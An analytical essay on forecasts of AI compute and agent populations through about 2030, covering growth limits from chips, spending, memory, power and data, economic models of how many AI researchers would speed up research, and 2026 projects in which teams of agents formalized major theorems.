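| Chips counted | Agents running at once | Full-time employees, by hours |
|---|---|---|
| All chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 720 million |
| The 20% that serve paying customers | 6.6 to 34 million | 28 to 144 million |
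| The 70% of those already installed | 4.6 to 24 million | 19 to 101 million |
| The half of those in use at a given time | 2.3 to 12 million | 10 to 50 million |

If the 20% already allows for chips that are idle or not yet installed, the second row is the better estimate. Either way, much of the missing capacity could come into use quickly if agents became valuable enough. A laboratory can move chips from experiments to inference much faster than it can build a data centre, and it can offer discounts to fill idle hours.

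### A glut or a shortage

The largest uncertainty in Li and Bye's estimate is whether companies will want so many agents. The revenue of leading AI developers has recently grown fivefold a year. If this continues, their combined annual revenue will be about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But to use 20% of the estimated computing power at current prices, customers would have to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, roughly three to five times as much as the trend suggests.

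The upper revenue figure is about twice the lower one, and the estimate for agents running on Claude Fable 5 also doubles, from 30 million to 60 million. The revenue calculation therefore appears to use that model. If so, each agent running nonstop for paying customers would bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour. Epoch AI put a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, so the agents would have to be about as useful per hour as engineers to be worth the price. At $50 an hour, $1 trillion would pay for about 2.3 million agents running nonstop, which would work as many hours as almost 10 million full-time employees.

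If prices fell, customers could use all the hardware without spending more. If an hour of an agent's time cost a third to a fifth as much, $1 trillion would buy all the capacity in the revenue calculation. The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling much faster than that, so customers may well use most of the chips. But developers would then earn far less per chip than current prices imply, and they might not be able to afford to keep building at the same rate.

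Epoch AI had the opposite concern in May 2026, when it compared the supply of tokens with several signs of demand. It estimated that GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could supply 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second. That supply grows 3.4-fold a year, while Google's token total and the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers have each been growing about tenfold a year.

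To estimate demand, Epoch AI looked at some of the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day if the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and roughly 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If that share of engineers used tokens at Meta's average rate or at Apple's spending limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

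Meta's 1 million tokens a day would give each employee about four AI workers by thinking speed, but between an eighth of a worker and 1.25 workers by the METR measure. Heavy token use may therefore add only a fairly modest amount of labour.

Supply may already fall short of this demand for agents with very long contexts, and could soon fall short for other agents. Suppose chips can produce 6 billion tokens a second, Epoch AI's figure for inputs of 25,000 tokens, while customers want 1 billion. If supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand tenfold, demand overtakes supply in about 20 months. Epoch AI expects such a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which would let the same chips run more agents.

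Epoch AI's two forecasts can both be right because they measure different things. The number of tokens can grow tenfold while revenue grows fivefold if the average price per token halves. Part of the growth in tokens comes from agents rereading cached text, which costs less to process and adds little to the work done. There could be too few chips to meet demand for the best agents at a low price, even if there were too few customers at $50 an hour.

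Demand has been moving towards agents. According to Quilici and colleagues, agents with long contexts now account for most of the text that models process for customers, and in April 2026 businesses began spending more on OpenAI's agents than on ChatGPT. This supports Li and Bye's decision to count agents, but it doesn't show how many agents customers will pay for.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

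Dario Amodei gave a simpler forecast in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected that by about 2027, the computers used to train a powerful AI would be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". At those speeds, each million copies would do as much work as 10 million to 100 million people working around the clock.

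Amodei based his claim of 10 to 100 times human speed on the observation that AI systems can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, the AI writes 25 words a second. People type about 52 words a minute, so the AI is almost 30 times as fast, but it is only about four times as fast as Epoch AI's estimate of human thought. Amodei's range is reasonable for reading and writing, but for work that is mostly thinking, it depends on a slower estimate of human thought, such as Aschenbrenner's.

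The main forecasts for 2027 are easier to compare when all of them use the hours of full-time employees.

| Forecast | Copies at once | Assumed speed | Full-time employees | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | millions | 10x to 100x | 42 to 420 million per million copies | One training cluster |
| Aschenbrenner | 1 million | 100x | 420 million | Chips for inference, less those kept for experiments |
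| Dean | 1 million | 50x | 210 million | 6% of one company's computing power |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 33 to 171 million | 1x | 140 to 720 million | All chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 |

Aschenbrenner's row shows the fastest setting he considers. The same chips could instead run 20 million copies at about five times human speed, for the same total of 100 million. He mentions that faster copies are somewhat less efficient, but his total does not include this loss, which can be large at very high speeds.

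The totals are similar even though the hardware ranges from a small part of one company's chips to three years of world production, mainly because Li and Bye don't adjust for speed, while the other forecasters multiply by 10 to 100. Dean expects copies to produce 500 words a second and calls this 50 times human thinking speed, which assumes that people think at 10 words a second. Using Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for human thinking, the copies would be 79 times as fast as a person. Using Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute, they would be 400 times as fast, and Dean's million copies would count as 1.7 billion full-time employees instead of 210 million.

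## How long tenfold growth can last

Effective compute for training could keep growing about tenfold a year until around 2028, but probably not for much longer. To increase physical compute fivefold a year, developers can train longer, use more of their chips for a single run and rent a larger share of the world's chips, but each of these has a limit. Once they reach those limits, training compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips. Sales of new computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, and that rate depends on companies spending about 70% more each year, starting from nearly $1 trillion.

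### Longer training runs

A training run that lasts too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, and a developer has to finish a run by a certain date. A run of L years gains from the extra time, but its chips and methods are L years old when it ends:

**effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)**

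This is largest when L = 1/g. With threefold yearly progress in algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly gain in price-performance, g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI arrives at the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, gave a limit of 14 to 15 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the best length falls to less than five months.

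Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. On that trend, they will reach the limit on run length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else makes up for it, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Algorithmic progress would then have to contribute a factor of 2.8 a year, instead of 2, to keep effective compute growing tenfold.

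A developer can make up the difference by training on more of its chips. If GPT-6 Astra's training took 100 days, it used the equivalent of about 270,000 H100s, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A developer that starts from that share and whose chips grow 2.5-fold a year could still increase training compute fivefold a year by doubling the share each year. The run would use a third of its chips after one year and two thirds after two, and in the third year it would need more chips than the developer has. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also projects that laboratories could sustain fivefold growth this way for one or two years. The extra chips would come from experiments and inference, so the developer could run fewer copies than its total computing power suggests.

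### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google's and Meta's frontier labs used perhaps another 15%. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, open-weight models, smaller developers, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

Laboratories can grow faster than the world's supply only by raising their share of it:

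**share after t years = share today × (laboratories' growth ÷ world growth)^t**

If the three laboratories start with 25% of the world total and grow fourfold a year while that total grows 2.5-fold, their share rises 1.6-fold a year and reaches 100% in about three years. If they grow threefold a year instead, it takes more than seven years.

| Laboratories' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years from 25% to 60% | Years from 25% to 100% |
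|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 4x | 3x | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 3x | 2.5x | 4.8 | 7.6 |

The 60% column is more realistic, because Google, Meta, Chinese companies and others will keep many chips for themselves. In that column, fourfold growth would end in late 2027 if we count from the end of 2025. Anthropic raises its own share when it rents a data centre from xAI, but deals among the three laboratories don't postpone that date because their combined share stays the same.

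OpenAI's plans already imply somewhat slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

Once the laboratories' share stops rising, the number of copies they can run will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, if the compute per copy stays the same.

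### Spending beyond $1 trillion

World spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, Epoch AI estimates. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output, or 3% of that of the United States. Each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing power each year, so spending has to grow about 1.7-fold for new computing power to grow 2.5-fold. Faster growth quickly becomes unaffordable:

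| Yearly growth in new computing power | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly spending after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49x | none | $1 trillion |
| 2.5x | 1.7x | $4.7 trillion |
| 4x | 2.7x | $19 trillion |
| 5x | 3.4x | $38 trillion |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so fourfold growth would take almost a fifth of it by the third year. Epoch AI concludes that growth at that rate would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

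The largest cloud companies are already running short of cash to invest. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has grown about 23%. Epoch AI projected that the spending would overtake the cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. All five remain profitable because they deduct the cost of equipment from profits gradually over its life, but they will have to draw on savings, borrow or issue shares to keep increasing their investment.

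Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not protect. Epoch AI infers that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That is plausible for the next year or two, but the deals rely on guarantees from a few large suppliers, and $50 billion is only a twentieth of current yearly spending.

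Spending hasn't slowed yet. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Analysts disagree about how much large cloud companies' capital spending will grow. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that these companies will spend $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay near that level until 2030. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine companies, four of them Chinese, will increase their spending from $957 billion to over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The consensus may be unreliable, because analysts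 raised their forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

If spending did level off, the world's computing power would still grow. Buyers will have acquired roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to about 50 million. The same money would buy about 45 million in 2027 and 67 million in 2028. The total would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, slowing to 1.5-fold by the fifth. After five years it would be more than 12 times as large, assuming owners retired no chips. If the compute needed per copy stayed constant, the number of copies could grow by the same factor.

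### Memory and packaging

In the short run, factory capacity limits how many AI chips companies can buy. An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers join in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI finds that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and CoWoS, the main packaging technology, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processors. AI companies can therefore still take processor capacity from makers of phones and computers, but getting more memory and packaging requires new factories or production lines.

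The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025. It could package about 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later.

Memory supply looks tighter. Industry sources say that by August manufacturers had already settled how to divide much of the next year's output (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). The chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading producer, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company repeated that the shortage would last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, but prices also suggest a shortage. According to Epoch AI's *The finances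 of AI*, memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

Manufacturers also have a reason not to build as fast as they can. A company that opens a factory just as AI spending levels off could lose a great deal of money. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of future overcapacity as well as present shortages.

Agents' long contexts take a lot of memory, so a memory shortage limits how many can run even more than it limits training, unless developers switch to models that need less memory.

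The shortage has not stopped growth. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the chips were more powerful.

### Power and building time

AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dean forecast that they would need 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027. About 50 of those would be in the United States, equal to roughly 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. If American demand then doubled every year, it would reach 400 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about 30% of that capacity. Power is therefore a manageable problem in most places now, but it could become severe after a few more doublings of demand.

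In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit and chip production the second. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a nine-month run of that size would need 21 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. At the efficiency Dean expects for 2027, those chips would draw about 12 gigawatts, as much as OpenAI may have in total at the end of that year.

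The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a fourteenth of what such a run needs. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, growth will have slowed to a little over twofold a year. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but this requires very fast connections between them.

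Larger projects take longer to complete. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build an ordinary large data centre, and four to five years to plan and build a new chip factory. Investors usually want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for one ten times as large, so longer projects also delay the next decision. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year. If so, a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on the trend would arrive around 2035.

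Some companies build much faster, as xAI did when it completed the first part of Colossus in 122 days. The predicted slowdown has also not appeared in spending. OpenAI expects to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, while Epoch AI calculated the delay from a trend in which OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year.

### Data

Under the Chinchilla rule, the data needed for a training run grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, data must grow 2.2-fold. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would use about 56 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 800 trillion. The amount of text people write doesn't grow that fast, so developers will have to repeat text, generate it or train on other kinds of data.

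Reinforcement learning partly avoids the shortage of text, since the model produces its own practice attempts. MacAskill and Moorhouse see signs that pretraining brings smaller gains than it used to and that training for reasoning accounts for more of the improvement. Training for reasoning also takes compute, so they expect its gains to slow eventually to the growth rate of total compute. A shortage of text may therefore change how developers use their compute before it limits how much they can use.

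### A ceiling on the next decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how far these trends can go if AI does not speed up its own development. They expect the largest training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, which takes GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Epoch AI's figure for 2030. They assume that algorithms keep improving in the same proportion to compute as before, which adds a factor of 1,000. Effective compute then grows ten million-fold over a decade:

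**(10,000 × 1,000)^(1/10) = 10^0.7 ≈ 5 times a year**

The fivefold figure is an average, so effective compute could grow tenfold a year for seven years and then stop, or grow quickly at first and slow down gradually.

Developers have already used some of this room. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 45 times GPT-4's, which leaves room for training compute to grow about 210-fold more. If algorithms improve in the same proportion, effective compute can grow about 12,000-fold more. At tenfold a year, that growth would last about four years. Spread evenly until early 2035, a decade after the estimate appeared, it would be about threefold a year.

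MacAskill and Moorhouse's ceiling for inference is less convincing. They assume that inference compute grows 2.5-fold a year for a decade, or about 10,000-fold in total. Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year would improve 54-fold in that time, so yearly spending would have to rise about 177-fold to supply the rest. Vanguard puts the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2025 at $416 billion. A 177-fold rise would bring that to over $70 trillion a year, which is most of the world's present output. Unless the economy grows enormously or chips improve much faster, the number of copies will grow more slowly than this assumption implies.

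### Checking earlier forecasts

In an April 2025 supply forecast for AI 2027, Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The forecast has held up well and was, if anything, too low.

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome or current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 40 million | just under 50 million |
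| Total at the end of 2027 | 100 million | about 120 million, if sales keep growing 2.5-fold |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion |

The spending figures may not cover exactly the same things, but the gap is large. Companies seem to have bought somewhat more computing power than Dean expected by paying much more for it. If so, factories limited supply less than the forecast assumed, but spending will reach its limits sooner.

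Dean correctly named memory and packaging as the main bottlenecks. Dean also expected processor supply to become a limit after 2027, slowing growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With Dean's 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips, new computing power would then grow only 1.7-fold a year.

Compute for the largest training runs has grown more slowly than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have gone from GPT-4's level to 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used about a third of that, though the estimate may be too low. From Astra's level, developers would reach the study's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030 if training compute grew fivefold a year, or in mid-2031 if it grew threefold. That level is still within reach, but the larger supply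 of chips has so far gone mostly into other uses, such as inference and experiments.

### Whether algorithms would slow down too

If growth in compute slows, algorithmic progress may slow too, because researchers need compute to test ideas. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI predicts that laboratories with less compute than the trend implies will run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer improvements. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar assumption in calculating their ceiling. They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows by three orders of magnitude for every four that compute grows.

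There are also reasons to expect algorithmic progress to continue. Even if compute grows more slowly, researchers will have more of it each year and could run more experiments. A laboratory that can't afford a much larger training run could use its chips for experiments instead, and would have more to gain from efficient methods. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop, since companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. AI systems may also take over some of the research, and in MacAskill and Moorhouse's rapid scenario this makes algorithms improve eightfold a year.

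The two views lead to quite different growth in effective compute:

| Yearly growth in physical training compute | Effective compute, if algorithms slow in proportion | Effective compute, if algorithms stay at 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 17x | 15x |
| 3x | 6.8x | 9x |
| 2.5x | 5.0x | 7.5x |
| 1.5x (roughly, flat spending) | 2.0x | 4.5x |

Compute and algorithms have both improved quickly throughout the period researchers have measured, so researchers can't tell from history how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed. Some slowing seems likely, since part of the measured progress came from methods that work better at larger scale. But algorithmic progress would probably slow proportionally less than compute growth, because better training data and many smaller improvements don't depend on ever larger runs. In both columns, tenfold growth ends once physical compute grows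 threefold a year or less.

### Three paths for the next five years

The final table shows how much effective compute grows if the yearly factor stays at 10, falls by the same proportion each year until it reaches 3 in the fifth year, or drops to 3 immediately. In the second case, the yearly factors are 10, 7.4, 5.5, 4.1 and 3.

| Yearly factor | After one year | After three years | After five years |
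|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 10x | 1,000x | 100,000x |
| Falls steadily from 10 to 3 | 10x | 405x | 4,900x |
| Drops to 3 at once | 3x | 27x | 243x |

Five more years of tenfold growth would exceed the 12,000-fold increase left under MacAskill and Moorhouse's ceiling, so that path probably requires AI to speed up its own development or the economy. An immediate drop to threefold growth would require investment to fall suddenly or algorithmic progress to fail, and neither has begun. The falling path fits the limits best, because longer training runs and larger shares of the world's chips can support growth for a year or two before spending and chip factories determine the rate. Five years on that path would produce the same increase as about three years and eight months of steady tenfold growth.

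## What more copies can and cannot speed up

Ten times as many AI researchers would probably make research only about three to six times as fast. Some would repeat one another's work, and others would have to wait for results. Discoveries also get harder to make as a field advances, so even a steady pace of progress takes more and more researchers.

### AI effort against human effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for very fast progress by comparing the growth of AI and human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. They expect it to grow at least as fast as the AI population, which they estimate grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. AI would then soon do most of the world's research, even if it did little at first.

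Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research effort as people do. If its contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would match theirs in about 17 months. At 7.5-fold, the better-supported rate for a fixed level of ability, it would take about 28 months. In the year after AI matches people, total research effort would grow 13-fold in the first case and just over fourfold in the second.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also state that AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort. They get this figure by dividing AI effort's yearly increase of 2,400% by human effort's 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, because AI effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 17.7 years.

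All of this assumes that AI can substitute for researchers. If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit how fast research can go. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, give the example of AI that can do 95% of research tasks. If the other 5% used to take 5% of researchers' time, people could now put 20 times as much effort into them, but research could never go more than 20 times as fast, however many copies worked on the rest. In Tadepalli's model, growth slows for this reason when the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

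Choosing what to study may be among the last research tasks that AI automates. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected coming up with good research ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. One pointed out that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal. A million copies with average judgement could test many mediocre ideas without finding the important ones.

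MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that tests of AI research ability use self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas researchers must choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment. They still think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and possibly within one.

### Why 100 times the workers may give 10 times the rate

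Economists often describe research with this formula:

**growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)**

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among people working at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1. β describes how much harder discoveries become as technology advances.

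If the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. The table shows other cases, before any slowdown from discoveries getting harder.

| Power (λ) | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x |
| 0.75 | 5.6x | 32x | 178x |
| 1 | 10x | 100x | 1,000x |

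MacAskill and Moorhouse use a power of 0.75, following a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models limits on AI development, uses a power of 0.5 for the computing power that goes into AI research, so four times the compute doubles the pace of research. If the number of AI researchers grows 7.5-fold in a year, research would speed up 4.5-fold with the first power or 2.7-fold with the second.

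Estimates of λ come from human researchers and may be too low for AI. When a profession expands, it tends to recruit less able people, which makes additional researchers look less useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent diminishing returns to this effect. AI copies avoid it because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. But new human researchers also bring knowledge and habits that their colleagues lack, and identical copies do not.

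The other part of the formula, β, explains why progress has not sped up as science has grown. Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a β of 2.4 to calculate how much research effort must increase to fit a century of progress into a decade. Multiplying the number of researchers by 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, makes progress ten times as fast. To keep up that pace as discoveries get harder, the number must then grow 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade. Together, these increases raise research effort about 620-fold.

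Ten years of the fivefold yearly growth in their conservative scenario would multiply AI research effort about ten million times. They calculate that this would produce a little over 300 years of progress in the decade, so research would average only about 30 times its usual speed.

The calculation covers only the thinking in research, but many fields also need laboratories, equipment and experiments that take a fixed time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that a century of progress in a decade would take another ten times as much effort. They argue that AI could design experiments far more carefully, replace some with simulations, and make enough progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science to offset slow progress elsewhere. But the factor of ten is a guess, and no amount of effort can speed up some work, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients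 for two years.

### More copies or faster ones

Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days. Any number of researchers can share 80 days of the work, but the other 20 days consist of steps that each depend on the one before. The table compares a project where those 20 days are spent thinking with one where they are spent waiting for experiments.

| Researchers | Days, if the 20 days are thinking | Days, if the 20 days are waiting |
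|---|---|---|
| 1 at human speed | 100 | 100 |
| 10 at human speed | 28 | 28 |
| 1,000 at human speed | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| 1 at ten times human speed | 10 | 28 |
| 100 at ten times human speed | 2.1 | 20.1 |

If the 20 days are spent thinking, one fast copy finishes in half the time 1,000 slower copies need. Running copies faster reduces the total text the chips produce, so a developer would do best to save the fastest copies for long chains of reasoning and use slower ones for work that divides easily. If the 20 days are spent waiting for experiments, only faster experiments can bring the project below 20 days.

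Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If five reviewers each miss an error 20% of the time, all five will miss it in about 1 in 3,000 cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 1 in 5 cases when they all have the same blind spots. Copies fall between these extremes because chance and different instructions make their answers vary.

Greater ability can matter more than the number or speed of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players.

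### Trammell's limit on parallel work

The usual formula for research puts no limit on how fast progress can go, given enough researchers, even if their number is raised to a power of only 0.5. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible.

A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. Doubling a laboratory's researchers may not double its progress, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Additional researchers help only if the laboratory can divide the research into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.

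Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, so better tools can raise the limit. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and adds them to the model:

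**effective research effort = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that can work in parallel)**

Trammell thinks research effort was usually the scarcer of the two in the past, so historical data give little information about the second limit. That limit could become important once companies can create millions of researchers.

Two things limit how much additional copies can speed up AI research. Experiments and training runs include computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make each one shorter. Researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over promising directions and combine their work.

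Virtual researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. After that, the limit rises only as fast as researchers find better ways to coordinate, which is a research problem too.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 virtual researchers and could coordinate up to 100,000. If the number of researchers grows 7.5-fold a year and the limit grows threefold, the laboratory reaches the limit in about two and a half years. From then on, its useful research effort grows threefold a year, although the number of researchers still grows 7.5-fold.

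The long-run result depends on how quickly coordination improves:

- If it keeps pace with research effort, the usual models are right.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

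Trammell does not conclude that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion of progress. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, and developers could train them to think in more varied ways. At present, though, Trammell considers their similarity a severe limitation. A hundred Einsteins, for example, might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr.

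A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with a related formula, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. MacAskill and Moorhouse set this formula to match a power of 0.75 at today's level of effort, then multiply effort by ten million. Technology's growth rate rises from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or 13-fold. Under the power formula it would rise about 180,000-fold, if discoveries did not get harder. The two formulas give similar results for small changes from today's level, so it is hard to determine from present data which is more accurate. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the logarithmic version no longer clearly leads to a century of progress in a decade.

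Trammell makes a strong case that a ceiling exists but doesn't estimate how high it is. If a laboratory could usefully coordinate 100 million researchers, the ceiling would make little difference for years. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

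### What teams of agents did in 2026

The best evidence that many agents can work well together comes from mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians had expected to spend years translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic, the agents' version has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

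The agents produced about 6 billion tokens of output. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work on METR's software tasks. At that rate, the agents' output would equal 3 to 30 years of work for one person. The comparison is rough because the work and the model were both different.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform that stores every theorem in a shared graph showing which results depend on which. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next and searched descriptions of existing theorems to find ones they could reuse. This is a clear example of Trammell's parallelization technology, because organising the work better enabled the agents to succeed.

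Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the agents divided the work into "cards", each containing one theorem to prove. Before anyone worked on a card, other agents usually checked whether its statement was true, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in the argument of another, which checked the point and dropped its planned approach. Copies of the same model can therefore correct one another, at least when they can test a claim by calculation. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, but the agents finished it that evening.

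The company Axiom Math reported a larger project in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The work exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

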